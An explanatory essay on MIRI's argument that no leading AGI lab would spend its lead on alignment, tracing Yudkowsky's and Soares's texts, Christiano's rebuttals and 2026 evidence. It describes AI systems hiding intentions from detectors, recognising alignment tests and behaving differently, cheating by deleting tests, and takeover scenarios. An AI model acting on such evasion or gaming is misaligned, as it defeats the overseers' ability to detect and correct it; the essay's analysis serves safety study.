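# MIRI's case that no leading AGI lab would spend its lead on alignment

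## What MIRI argued about an AGI lab's lead

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI smarter than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it, and Nate Soares was its executive director in 2017. Between 2017 and 2022 they argued that the first project able to build artificial general intelligence would need a long head start to make it safe, and that no existing project was fit to use one. MIRI has since turned to policy, and its *The Problem* calls on governments to halt development.

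Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and learn across domains at least as well as people can. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, even when it is far more capable than they are. Yudkowsky (2022) wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he would settle for an AGI that performs one world-changing engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. When he calls alignment too slow or too hard, he is judging it by this low standard, not by perfection.

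A project's lead is the time between when it could build AGI and when the next project could. Spending, or burning, a lead means using that time for safety work or redesign instead of more capability. In MIRI's view, this helps only if the leader also ends the acute risk period, when some project could destroy the world with AGI and nothing prevents it. Otherwise, rivals catch up and one of them builds an unaligned system anyway. Yudkowsky calls the remedy a pivotal act, a large action taken with an AGI that stops others from building a dangerous one. His usual example is melting all the world's GPUs, the processors that AI runs on. In *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), the first in a series of published chats, he explained that he uses this example to convey how much power such an act requires. He said the act he actually has in mind, which he did not name, would be easier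 to align.

### Who wrote what, and when

Several of the texts were published years after they were written. The earliest, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), came out in April of that year. A colleague of Soares wrote it up and credited the ideas to him in a footnote. In July 2017, Soares wrote a list for a private exchange of discoveries that could force a leading team to stop and rebuild its system. He released it only in July 2022, as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* (2022).

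*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) is Yudkowsky's November 2017 reply to an AI researcher who had asked what qualities a good AGI project would need. People often wrongly credit it to Soares. MIRI published it on 30 May 2022. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI colleague, explained in the comments that staff had wanted to release it for years but never managed a revision they liked, so they published the draft almost unedited. He added that by then Yudkowsky and Soares felt their own alignment research had failed and were no longer concentrating on it.

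MIRI's fullest statement of strategy is a section called "strategic background", which MIRI (2017) placed inside a fundraising appeal on 1 December 2017.

The next substantial texts came four years later. The *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* are logs of chats between Yudkowsky, Soares and researchers from other organisations, among them Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center. The chats took place from September to November 2021, and the last logs came out at the end of February 2022, according to MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022). In a separate group chat in early September 2021, Yudkowsky took questions about AGI from invited and mostly anonymous participants. MIRI (2021) published a transcript on 11 November. Bensinger, in *2021 MIRI Conversations*, lists that chat as a related post rather than part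 of the series, but it contains Yudkowsky's plainest remarks on what the labs would do with a lead.

*AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, closes the sequence. Yudkowsky (2022) dated it 5 June 2022, six days after *Six Dimensions* appeared. But the two were written more than four years apart, and Yudkowsky's hopes fell a good deal in between.

### The strategy of 2017

In April 2017, senior staff at MIRI thought AGI was nearer than they had previously believed. MIRI gave several reasons: money and excitement in AI research were growing; DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory now named AGI as their goal; there were clearer signs that such groups could make a profit; and DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without any new conceptual breakthrough. The shift was moderate, and MIRI's researchers disagreed, but their pooled estimate was still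 a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist in 2035.

The prospect of early AGI changed MIRI's plans. If AGI came early, few newcomers would enter the field before it arrived, and the groups already at work would have more influence over the outcome. MIRI therefore put more effort into its relations with OpenAI and DeepMind. It also kept some of its new research private, partly because publishing results might speed up AGI and leave less time for alignment.

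In the update, MIRI also promised further essays, including one on why alignment might require "a major multi-year investment of research effort". MIRI placed this effort "in the near future", meaning before anyone could build AGI, though later readers could easily take it for a statement about leads. The update doesn't discuss how far ahead of another one project might be. MIRI added in parentheses that an effort of this size might be close to sufficient, which is more hopeful than anything Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 or 2022.

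The lead comes in with the December text. MIRI started there from the outcome it wanted, asked what the likeliest way to reach it would be, and repeated the question until it arrived at something people could do at once. The chain has eight steps:

1. In the long run, humanity works out what the best possible future is and brings it about. Nobody can yet describe that future with confidence, and anyone who rushes to lock in one idea of it is likely to make catastrophic mistakes.
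2. To avoid such haste, humanity needs a stable period in which to gain judgment and knowledge, and perhaps to solve alignment for fully autonomous AGI.
3. Before that, the acute risk period has to end, since irreversible decisions under severe time pressure would go badly.
4. Ending it takes some technology powerful enough to remove the risk.
5. The likeliest way to get that technology soon enough is to have AGI systems develop it by carrying out a small set of limited science and engineering tasks. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before anything else that could do the job.
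6. Those systems should be aligned and have the bare minimum of capability for the task, because every further capability makes alignment harder.
7. Such a system would come from an "operationally adequate" project with a technological edge (7a), whose developers understand in detail how their system solves problems and what each part of it is doing (7b).
8. That understanding is attainable only if leading researchers steer, well in advance, toward kinds of AGI that are easy to understand and align.

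In step 7a, an operationally adequate project has seven qualities. It has strong opsec (operational security, the protection of its code and models against theft) and closure (the ability to keep its ideas from spreading). It also has trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, security mindset, sufficient resources, and a heavy priority on alignment work. Bensinger explained in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* that by trustworthy command MIRI meant that everyone in charge understands how dangerous alignment is, and that non-technical leaders will not object if the technical ones have to delete the code or abort the project. The copy of the appeal that MIRI (2017) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum uses the phrase "strategically adequate" instead of "operationally adequate".

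The project also needs a lead "large enough" to spend a substantial amount of time on safety measures. MIRI gave no figure, but it said under step 8 that most approaches to AGI could not be made safe after the fact "without long, multi-year delays". The lead a project needs therefore depends partly on choices its researchers made years earlier. A team that had raced ahead with an opaque design might need a longer lead than it could get over its rivals, when a modest lead might have been enough with a transparent design. For this reason MIRI aimed its own research at step 8 and did not try to build AGI.

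In December 2017, MIRI wrote that it did not believe any existing project met all of the conditions, "though we see various ways that projects could reach this threshold". Summaries tend to omit the second half of that sentence.

Bensinger corrected two common misreadings of the eight steps. The steps describe what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things turned out well, but some people took them for MIRI's own plan of work. Because the steps assume a good outcome, they don't include an estimate of how likely one is. MIRI wanted developers to over-engineer the system for safety and keep its capabilities small, but other people read "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI" and concluded that MIRI wanted developers to do a little safety work and deploy at once.

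### Four claims in one

The usual short version of all this is that no leading AGI lab would spend its lead on alignment. That sentence runs together four claims, which Yudkowsky and Soares made at different times and with very different degrees of conviction:

- A lead will be too short for the work that alignment requires.
- A lead will leak away, through theft or publication, before the project can use it.
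- No project is organised in such a way that it could use a lead well.
- No project will choose to spend its lead on safety.

The claims in MIRI's argument can be true or false independently of each other. A lab with sincere leaders and perfect security still fails if alignment takes three years and the next lab is one year behind. If alignment took a month, nearly any lead would be long enough, and the outcome would depend on whether the lab chose to spend that month on alignment. The problems also need different remedies, since secrecy won't make a lab's leaders willing to stop, and persuading them to stop won't keep the code from being stolen.

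Yudkowsky pressed the claim that a lead will be too short harder than any other, but he did so in 2021 and 2022. MIRI's December 2017 text sets only the condition that the lead be large enough. By the time of his chat with Ngo, Yudkowsky was predicting a period of three months to two years in which only a very few actors had AGI. He called this the best case, in which many social difficulties had already gone away.

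The worry about leaks appears in every text from the end of 2017 onward, and it covers ideas as much as code. In the September 2021 group chat, Yudkowsky warned against waiting until AGI was obviously near before closing a project to outsiders, because by then the project would have published almost everything a competitor needed, and the competitor might be three months behind.

Yudkowsky wrote in November 2017 that a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had "literally zero projects" to join. In a milder public statement a month later, MIRI said that organisational conditions had not yet been met.

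The texts contain much less support for the claim that no project will choose to spend its lead, at least for the leading labs. Yudkowsky did say in the group chat that many current actors would be eager to build an unaligned AGI because they thought it would be exciting or profitable and did not expect it to destroy the world. He was accusing them more of disbelief than of recklessness. In *AGI Ruin* he complained of large actors whose leaders openly disdained talk of AGI safety, but his example was Facebook AI Research, which he treated as a follower. Elsewhere in the same list, contrary to the usual summary of MIRI's case, he imagined a leader showing restraint. In his scenario, DeepMind refuses to run a dangerous system, but the world still ends two years later because Facebook's laboratory has caught up.

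### Whether the obstacle is technical or social

A participant in the September 2021 chat asked Yudkowsky whether his grim outlook came mainly from technical difficulties or from social ones. He replied, "Technical difficulties". Even if the social situation were vastly better, he said, a handful of cooperating projects could not prevent somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone three months or two years later. He thought a handful of major governments couldn't prevent it either, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

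The participant objected that this sounded like a coordination failure on the largest scale, since humanity as a whole could decline to build AGI. Yudkowsky answered that the problem was technical relative to any level of coordination he found remotely plausible. The objection seems right within its limits, because Yudkowsky's answer assumes that nobody would stop AI development worldwide. Under that assumption, the only thing left to improve is the speed of alignment. Someone who thinks a worldwide halt is attainable would see the same situation as a political problem, and MIRI moved some way toward that view when it later began asking governments for a halt.

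Yudkowsky said the leading projects did not have enough time to align a system strong enough to stop the next group. Another participant then restated the argument as an inequality. In this version, the nearest competitor is at most N years behind, where N is less than two, and building an aligned AGI takes more than N years even for a project that could already build an unaligned one.

Based on what he knew in 2021, he did not think two years would be enough either. He thought alignment needed what he called a "miracle", which MIRI explains in its index to the conversations as some welcome fact that contradicts his model of the problem. He still thought leads mattered, because the work after the miracle would take some minimum amount of time, and a project would have to finish it without publishing or demonstrating any intermediate results.

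In a preface to the transcript, Yudkowsky wrote that at least some of the top people in AGI, "say at Deepmind and Anthropic", would rather coordinate than destroy the world. He was gloomy about what would happen once the technology spread beyond them. He expected DeepMind to reach AGI first and another lab to follow within a year. If the second lab were Anthropic, he could "maybe" see it holding back too. After two years, the technology would start to reach Facebook's laboratory, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies stealing code from one another, and then he could not see how the world would survive. He still advised anyone who would rather coordinate to join whoever was in the lead, without being too picky, because he thought it better for the world to end in a year than immediately.

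## Why MIRI expected alignment to take longer than a lead lasts

Whether a lead will be too short depends on how much work it takes to get from a first AGI to a safe one, and on how soon somebody else will be able to build AGI. MIRI estimated both by judgement, without measurements. Soares described the work in some detail in 2017, and Yudkowsky guessed in 2021 how long rivals would take to catch up.

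### What could force a lab to stop and rebuild

Soares's list of July 2017 begins with an imaginary lab, DeepAI, which has pushed toward AGI as fast as it reasonably could. It scaled up the methods of the day, training big neural networks as single wholes and using plenty of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by earning rewards. The resulting system can learn and reason across domains. It isn't dangerous yet, but if DeepAI recklessly pursued more capability, it could have the system improving itself within a year. Soares asked what the team might now discover that would force it to redesign, recode or retrain large parts of the system.

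To build an alarm that goes off when the system thinks about something forbidden, the team would first have to recognise such thoughts inside the machine. There may be no single place to look, because each thought arises from many scattered parts acting on one another. Even if the engineers collect the data, a simple classifier may fail to interpret it, just as a 2017 program could detect the sentiment of a scientific paper but not its content. The system's internal language may also change faster than the monitoring tools can follow. Since nobody designed the system for monitoring, the team may have to reorganise its code before live checks can run without slowing it down intolerably.

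Choosing a goal could be harder still. Say DeepAI wants the system to design a nanofabricator, a machine that builds things at the scale of molecules. Until now the team has steered the system only through rewards computed from large amounts of data, and there is no data on nanofabricators that almost work. The alternative is to find the concept of a nanofabricator inside the system and make that its goal. The team would need an interface it never built, and translation tools precise enough not to pick out a similar concept by mistake. It would then have to connect the concept to whatever drives the system's behaviour, which may not be in one central place. The system may be many processes that work together only because doing so earns reward. One process puts its output where another will look for it only as long as both are pursuing reward, so changing the target would break the connection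 between them.

Safety features the team adds late can also damage the rest of the system. In one of Soares's examples, the team forbids the system to think about ways of deceiving people, and the system can no longer ask its programmers clarifying questions. In another, a ban on thinking about geopolitics stops the system from thinking at all, because a crucial part had been managing internal resources using hypothetical questions about geopolitics. A cruder ban leaves the system working, but the system switches to the nearest strategy the ban doesn't cover. Soares expected a proper fix to require a new architecture and a lot of retraining.

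Other flaws appear only as the system becomes more capable. Soares imagined a system that assigns credit to its own parts through a kind of internal market. With more resources, a few groups of parts accumulate most of the wealth and the system stops working properly. More careful testing at the earlier stage would not have found this flaw, because the parts were still in balance.

Soares assumed in all these cases that the team would notice the problem, but he worried about how long a repair would take. Removing a symptom is usually much quicker than fixing its cause, which may run through the whole design. He compared adding a feature to Twitter with adding the same feature to a bare copy that somebody wrote in an afternoon. A team with rivals behind it will be tempted to remove only the symptom. The bug then comes back, as it would in ordinary software, but in an AGI each such patch also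 removes a warning sign. Eventually the detectors stop going off although the cause is still there, and the team has no warning left that the system is unsafe to run. Yudkowsky argued similarly in item 27 of *AGI Ruin* that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly reduces those thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect.

Soares wrote of "many months" for several of the repairs but never added up the time, and he called the list a brainstorm. The list makes a long delay plausible because it includes many separate problems that could each cause one, but it isn't evidence of how many of those problems a real lab would face.

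When Soares released the list in 2022, he warned that it could mislead in another way, because the real difficulty comes earlier and is "more embarrassing". He now expected a team to have a big pile of numbers and some tools that give glimpses of the system's shallower thoughts, rather than the mostly sound system with a few faults he had pictured before. The glimpses would show that the system was trying to kill everyone, and the team would have no idea how to change that. It could only train against the tools themselves, which would teach the system to think about killing people where the tools couldn't see. One reader commented that wherever Soares had written that a team must refactor its code, the team might be in the worse position of having no workable plan and using up its lead on brainstorming sessions.

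The caveat matters because a long enough lead would solve the problem if repairs took twenty months, but no particular lead is long enough if nobody knows how to make them. By 2021 Yudkowsky was close to thinking that nobody knew how, though he never called alignment impossible. In the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, he guesses that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that work, could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. On that guess, nearly all the time needed for alignment would be spent finding out what works, but even six months is twice the shortest lead he thought likely.

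### How long until somebody goes ahead

Yudkowsky put the nearest rivals three months to two years behind the leader. In the September 2021 group chat, he described how that lead could shrink. Researchers can disclose a result in stages, first quietly inside the lab, then in an announcement with a demonstration, then by publishing a paper, then the code, and finally the trained model. Each step helps rivals more and earns the researcher more prestige. Theft can erase the lead faster than publication. Yudkowsky imagined the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services each stealing a copy of an AGI's code. China and Russia sensibly decide not to run it, but France gives its copy to three French companies, and everyone dies.

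Yudkowsky expected much the same if the technology spread without theft. Even if the first three groups to reach AGI all held back, the fourth would go ahead. So a careful leader has until a group that won't wait reaches AGI, which may be later than when the next group does. But the leader can't count on that extra time. Yudkowsky also worried that builders who feared an arms race would push too fast, too early.

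Items 3 to 7 of *AGI Ruin* argue that waiting is not enough. According to item 4, two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do the same. If all the powerful actors refrain together, they delay the deadline but don't remove it, unless hardware and software progress both stop completely worldwide. Item 3 adds that the leader gets only one try at running a dangerously intelligent system. Researchers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but they can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone. Yudkowsky thought that either a deadline with unlimited retries or a single try with unlimited time would be a terrible challenge on its own. With both constraints, a lab can't keep failing until something works, as scientists usually do with a hard problem.

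Yudkowsky argued that it would not help the leader to build something too weak to be dangerous. A sponge is very safe too, he said, but building one doesn't prevent Facebook's laboratory from destroying the world six months later. The leader has to carry out its pivotal act while very few others have an AGI, and in item 7 he denied that a weak, safe version of such an act exists. Stopping every other AGI project takes a great deal of power, and if people could work out how to do it with their present abilities, they could do it now without waiting for AI.

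Item 26 applies the same reasoning to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. If a lab uses interpretability to discover that a medium-strength system is planning to kill everyone, it can refuse to run that system, but it still won't know how to build a stronger one without such a plan.

The condition for success is easy to write down. Let *A* be the months of alignment work that remain when a lab first becomes able to build AGI, *D* the months it then needs to deploy the system and carry out the pivotal act, and *L* the months left before somebody else goes ahead. The lab succeeds only if

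*A* + *D* ≤ *L*

To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose alignment needs 24 months and the lead is 12. A lab that devotes its entire lead to safety is half finished when a rival launches. If a thief copies the code at the start, the lead falls to 3 months and the lab completes an eighth of the work. With strict secrecy from the beginning, the lead might be 24 months, but the lab would finish alignment on the last day, with no time to use the result. If the pivotal act takes another 3 months, the lab needs a 27-month lead.

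This lab fails in every version of the example, even though it is always willing to spend its lead. It could have done better by working years in advance to reduce *A*, as MIRI's 2017 strategy recommended. If a transparent design needed only 9 months of further work, the ordinary 12-month lead would just be enough. A real lab would also have to choose without knowing *A* or *L*.

### Whether AI could do the alignment work

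Early in his September 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo said he was more hopeful partly because AIs will at some point be doing most of the work. If they can do alignment research, the time alignment needs might shrink enough to fit within even a short lead. Ngo suggested that the pivotal act could be to use an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than people can.

Yudkowsky thought solving alignment was one of the more dangerous things to ask of an AI, because the system would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He preferred a system that designs tiny machines and thinks about as little else as possible. He said a lab that could align an AI well enough to do alignment research should carry out an easier pivotal act first. Soares's list includes a similar problem, in which the system can repair its own flaws only if the team lets it rewrite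 itself too fast or too extensively for anyone to review.

Ngo answered that an AI that had learned mainly to predict things or prove theorems might become far better than people at mathematics without pursuing goals in the world. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought a shallow system might prove a theorem mildly beyond human reach by combining an enormous number of memorised patterns, but he saw no significant overlap between that and solving alignment. AI systems have since proved major open conjectures, which is a point in Ngo's favour. This doesn't settle their disagreement, because a computer can check a formal proof, but no such checker exists for a solution to alignment.

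A participant in the group chat proposed using AI only to automate tasks that people know how to check, and building up from there to the difficult designs. Yudkowsky objected that this would take too long. He said DeepMind would do things the easy way, and China would steal its code and end the world with it while the careful route still needed some fifty years of research to get anywhere.

### Christiano's case for gradual progress

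In his essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano argued that AI would transform the world gradually before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky wrote a running criticism of the essay on 14 September 2021, and the two then argued about it in a chat that MIRI published on 22 November. Christiano counted progress as gradual if the world economy doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He pictured AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, then doubling it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. By then, he thought, the industry would have put trillions of dollars into research, and no company could leap ahead of it as DeepMind once had in Go.

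Such a crowded industry would leave the leader with a very short lead. But a short lead matters less on the view Christiano (2022) set out in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to *AGI Ruin*. He expected researchers to do much of the alignment work before anybody has a system that could kill everyone, with help from steadily better AI. He accepted that there is only one critical try, but thought researchers can learn from experiments and failures before it. He also thought that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can greatly speed up alignment research.

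Christiano also called the notion of a pivotal act misguided. He argued that aligned AI could reduce the danger gradually by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking up resources that a hostile AI could otherwise use to grow. If so, the leader doesn't have to complete one enormous task before the next lab arrives, and the inequality above is too strict. But companies can sell valuable AI without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time. He thought this made the institutional problem "vastly harder".

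Yudkowsky had replied in 2021 that steady technical progress can have sudden effects. In a nuclear pile, a chain reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, but grows explosively if the factor is 1.001. Similarly, an AI that could hide 95% of its intentions would keep quiet for fear of discovery, then act once it could hide all of them. He allowed that a company might make money for six months from a weaker version of the decisive technology. But if getting from that version to a system that could protect the world took longer than six months, another group would build the fatal one in the meantime.

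Most of this was hard to test in 2021. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, lc, a pseudonymous writer who is not an alignment researcher, went through Yudkowsky's list item by item and judged that four years of progress had fit Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's. As Christiano had predicted, companies were training AI on large numbers of short tasks, and people were then using it in larger collaborative projects. AI was already doing a lot of work in AI research, and the sharp jump in capability that Yudkowsky expected had not happened.

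One commenter objected that danger might stay near zero while capability climbs steadily, and then rise sharply, in which case the calm so far is weak evidence. Another, who had just spoken to Christiano, reported that Christiano now gave only a 40% chance to gradual progress by his own definition. Christiano seems to have been right about how AI would develop up to the spring of 2026, but Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens after that.

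### What a lead is worth in 2026

The value of a lead of a few months depends on the pace of progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. METR used to estimate that this length doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* gives a newer estimate of about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. A follower would have needed about 23 months to make up a tenfold gap in task length at the old rate, and would need about 12 at the new one. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, also found a speed-up on other measures, but not on one that allows models only five attempts at a piece of code and no outside tools.

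lc challenged Yudkowsky's claim that weak actors soon catch up. The resources needed to train a leading model have grown exponentially since 2022, and lc thought governments could hold AI back for well over two years if they were serious about it. This is a fair objection to item 4 as Yudkowsky wrote it, and it makes the home hobbyists of his 2021 scenario less of a worry. It does little for a lab whose nearest rival is another company with comparable resources.

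### Progress on alignment in 2026

Nobody can yet measure how long it takes to align an AGI, but the behaviour of current models is some evidence. MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down, but lc observed that today's AI agents accept new instructions mid-task without resisting. In the comments, one reader added that models now cheat less often on programming tasks by deleting the tests they are supposed to pass. Another replied that nobody knows what preferences current models have or how to choose them reliably. If so, developers may have removed what Soares calls a symptom without fixing its cause.

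Alignment tests are meanwhile becoming less reliable as warnings. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor examined 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability for METR in November 2026. They found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish the alignment tests from the capability tests, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test could pass it and behave differently elsewhere.

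*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) described a case close to what Soares expected, in which flaws appear as capability rises. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in new ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The episode fits Christiano's account well, since the company learned from a failure that killed nobody. But Soares was right that new abilities would bring new flaws and that a lab would have to stop to deal with them.

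Ngo hopes that AI will do most of the alignment work. lc pointed out that labs already train models to do parts of it, such as interpretability tasks and catching other models when they cheat. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that models are much worse at this than at software engineering, and very poor at conceptual research. Another commenter argued that automated research had so far produced stronger published results in safety than in capabilities. Habryka answered that those results weren't central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence. If he is right, AI will shorten the race to AGI by more than it shortens the time alignment takes, and the leading lab will be worse off than before.

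## Why MIRI judged no AGI project fit to use a lead

In *Six Dimensions*, his November 2017 reply to an AI researcher, Yudkowsky named six qualities without which a project would waste even a long lead. They match the seven qualities in MIRI's strategy text of the following month, except that he combined security mindset and the priority on alignment work into one, alignment mindset.

The researcher asked what minimal, adequate and good performance would look like on each dimension. Yudkowsky answered that he mostly saw a sharp line between adequate and inadequate, but he gave a scale on which "token" and "improving" are both failing grades.

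| Dimension | Token | Improving | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody in control opposes the very idea of aligning AGI or wants an AGI in every household | A contract gives control of the code and ideas to a research group that understands alignment, and not to the board | Everyone in command, including every board member, understands the danger, and the board lets technical leaders keep a means of erasing the disks |
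| Closure | Researchers can keep a discovery secret, at some personal cost | A closed group inside the project keeps its work from outsiders, with the leaders' approval | Everyone agrees with the secrecy, and people learn only what they need to know |
| Opsec | Strangers can't wander through the building | An amateur can't steal the code, and members of the closed group sign confidentiality agreements | A major government can't steal the code unnoticed without unusual effort; all staff pass strict screening; the code runs on guarded machines with no outside connection |
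| Common good commitment | Leaders don't praise dictatorship, and they talk vaguely about sharing the benefits | Leaders, staff and funders openly favour a good future for everyone and would release a cancer cure if they had one | Moral humility changes what the project does: it puts not harming humanity ahead of its own bright ideas |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that an AI won't automatically do what they want, and have hired people to work on it | The safety group's technical work is neither obvious nor wrong, and leaders expect alignment to take extra effort | A technical lead who can invent deep safety measures has almost unlimited influence, and everyone expects alignment to be extremely hard |
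| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | Roughly the level of Facebook's AI laboratory in 2017 | A two-year lead over everyone else, which rivals might not close even if they tried |

Yudkowsky also described higher levels, but he warned against pursuing some of them, such as military-grade security. That would need the backing of a state, and he doubted that a state-backed project could keep trustworthy people in command. As Bensinger understood the scale, Yudkowsky gave a project a real chance of success only if it was adequate on all six dimensions, and a tiny chance if it fell short on any of them.

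Two projects can't fix their weaknesses by merging. If a project that screens all its staff joins one that only has them sign confidentiality agreements, the merged project has unscreened staff and is about as secure as the weaker of the two. Yudkowsky thought much the same held for the other dimensions. Resources are an exception, since money and computing power add up.

### How a project loses its lead

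The strict demands for secrecy come from Yudkowsky's prediction that any project would spend at least a year with a system that could already destroy the world but that it could not yet trust to carry out a pivotal act. A careful team gives up some capability to keep its system understandable. Anyone who gets hold of the code can reverse those choices, remove the safety measures and run the system at full power. That takes far less time than finishing the alignment work, so the project has to keep the code away from everyone who might try it for a year or more.

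A project's own board can waste its lead. Say a lab has a 12-month lead and its safety team needs eight of those months for a redesign. If the board overrules the team in the second month and releases the system, the other ten months are lost. Yudkowsky's examples in 2017 were Larry Page of Google, who he believed expected AGI to be friendly by default, and Elon Musk, then on OpenAI's board, who had apparently wanted to open-source even superhuman AI. OpenAI's leaders can still override its safety advisory group, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade AI companies, recommends removing that ability.

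A project with poor closure loses its lead because rivals learn its ideas. Yudkowsky guessed that someone who had learned a careful project's main insights could build an unalignable AGI with a tenth of the labour. Someone who stole the code would have even less work to do.

A project with no commitment to the common good might keep its lead and complete its pivotal act. Yudkowsky expected the first aligned AGI to be a limited system that could not defend itself against an unrestricted superintelligence. Its operators would therefore have to keep anyone else from building one, and would end up with a veto over every later use of AGI. If they were the wrong people, the careful work done during the lead would have put them in charge of the future.

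Without alignment mindset, a project spends its lead on the wrong work. Suppose a team proposes two safety measures that would each take eight months, and one of them only hides the problem. Leaders who can't tell which one that is may well choose the one that looks better in a demonstration. The tests then go well, and the project discovers its mistake only when the system is powerful enough for the mistake to matter.

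Yudkowsky thought alignment mindset was the hardest of the six to obtain. A project can hire guards and buy computers, but he knew of almost nobody who could serve as technical lead. Besides himself, he named only Paul Christiano as having attempted alignment work of the necessary depth, and he thought Christiano's approach was far too costly to work.

A project needs enough resources to have a lead at all. In 2017, Yudkowsky set the minimum lead over less cautious rivals at one year and called two years adequate. By September 2021 he doubted that even two years would be enough, so a project that fully met his 2017 standard would probably have failed his later one.

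### The verdicts on DeepMind and OpenAI

In 2017 Yudkowsky considered DeepMind the obvious candidate for adequate resources, because it had many excellent researchers and tools that it did not share, but it fell short in other respects. He thought there might be a chance of saving the world if DeepMind created a closed group with adequate security, put trustworthy people in charge and somehow gave the group alignment mindset. He also believed that DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, had been trying to build such a lead until Musk helped found OpenAI and set off an arms race.

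He placed OpenAI further behind on several dimensions. He wrote that its safety research was significantly better than DeepMind's but still did not apply to serious AGI. He thought both organisations were still at the lowest level on alignment mindset and had a long way to go on commitment to the common good, although he considered the latter one of the easier dimensions to improve. If he had a lot of money and wanted to make OpenAI a serious contender, he would start a separate organisation with whichever of its researchers passed screening.

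These verdicts are nine years old. OpenAI was then a two-year-old nonprofit, and Anthropic did not exist. The verdicts are evidence of how Yudkowsky applied his standard, but not of how either company would score today.

### Incentives to publish and to skip checks

A project can fail to keep its research closed without any bad intentions. In a September 2021 group chat that MIRI published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky described the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up by publishing. The researcher who publishes gets the rewards, while everyone loses some of that time, so even a researcher who would like the field to slow down is better off publishing.

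Yudkowsky thought it was futile to ask everyone to act against their incentives. He wanted DeepMind to let researchers keep discoveries secret, even from most of their colleagues, and still earn promotions. He said a rule that kept ideas within the company would not be enough, because if 150 people know an idea, some will chat about it with outsiders over a beer, and people of doubtful loyalty will copy the code once a crisis begins.

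Yudkowsky wanted to test a few of his ideas in a large, closed project full of trustworthy people, but he said nobody seemed able to run one. A participant thought this was too gloomy, arguing that DeepMind and OpenAI already kept some work unpublished, that finding five trustworthy researchers should not be impossible, and that money could buy the computing power. Yudkowsky said he would be very interested in working with such a group if DeepMind set one up. He evidently thought a willing lab could become closed enough.

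In the edited copy of *AGI Ruin* on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky writes that people who say they are building AGI put less effort into finding flaws in their plans than engineers put into double-checking an ordinary bridge. He says they argue about who should own the bridge, but not about how strong the steel has to be. He also thinks safety researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed. He expects that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise, because the field can't recognise real progress. In a world that was going to survive, he writes, the people in charge would look for the flaws in their own plans rather than leave that to critics.

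Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes explains in *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI* why the comparison with bridges is partly unfair. He used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for a probe that flew through the sun's corona. Those engineers knew exactly what each part was supposed to do, just as a bridge designer knows how far the bridge may sway under a given load and wind. Nobody could write such a specification for an AGI that founds and runs a company. In 1994 no one could have told Jeff Bezos how to run a cloud computing business, because the business did not exist yet, and an AGI would be valuable because it could invent things like that.

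But Byrnes thinks an AGI is like his colleagues' sensor in that it has to work on its first critical try. They could test the sensor for heat and radiation on the ground, but it had to work the first time it entered the corona. Engineers manage this by understanding a system deeply enough to predict its behavior in new conditions, and by checking those predictions against many safe tests. Byrnes considers these practices the bare minimum for AGI, but he doesn't know how to apply them.

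A commenter suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks instead. Byrnes replied that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and hopeless at high speed in cold rain. His point weakens Yudkowsky's accusation of carelessness, since even a very diligent lab could not yet check an AGI the way engineers check a bridge. But it doesn't make the labs more ready to use a lead, because they would first have to develop a way to check.

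### What has to go right inside the organisation

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (posting as So8res, July 2022) gave a rough model of why he put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. He listed conditions that the world, the technical work and the leading organisation would all have to meet. Several of the organisational conditions repeat those in *Six Dimensions*. The first teams with AGI would have to care about alignment in the right way and avoid leaking the technology or the insights behind it. Soares thought that keeping insights secret might mean having three years to work out alignment rather than six months.

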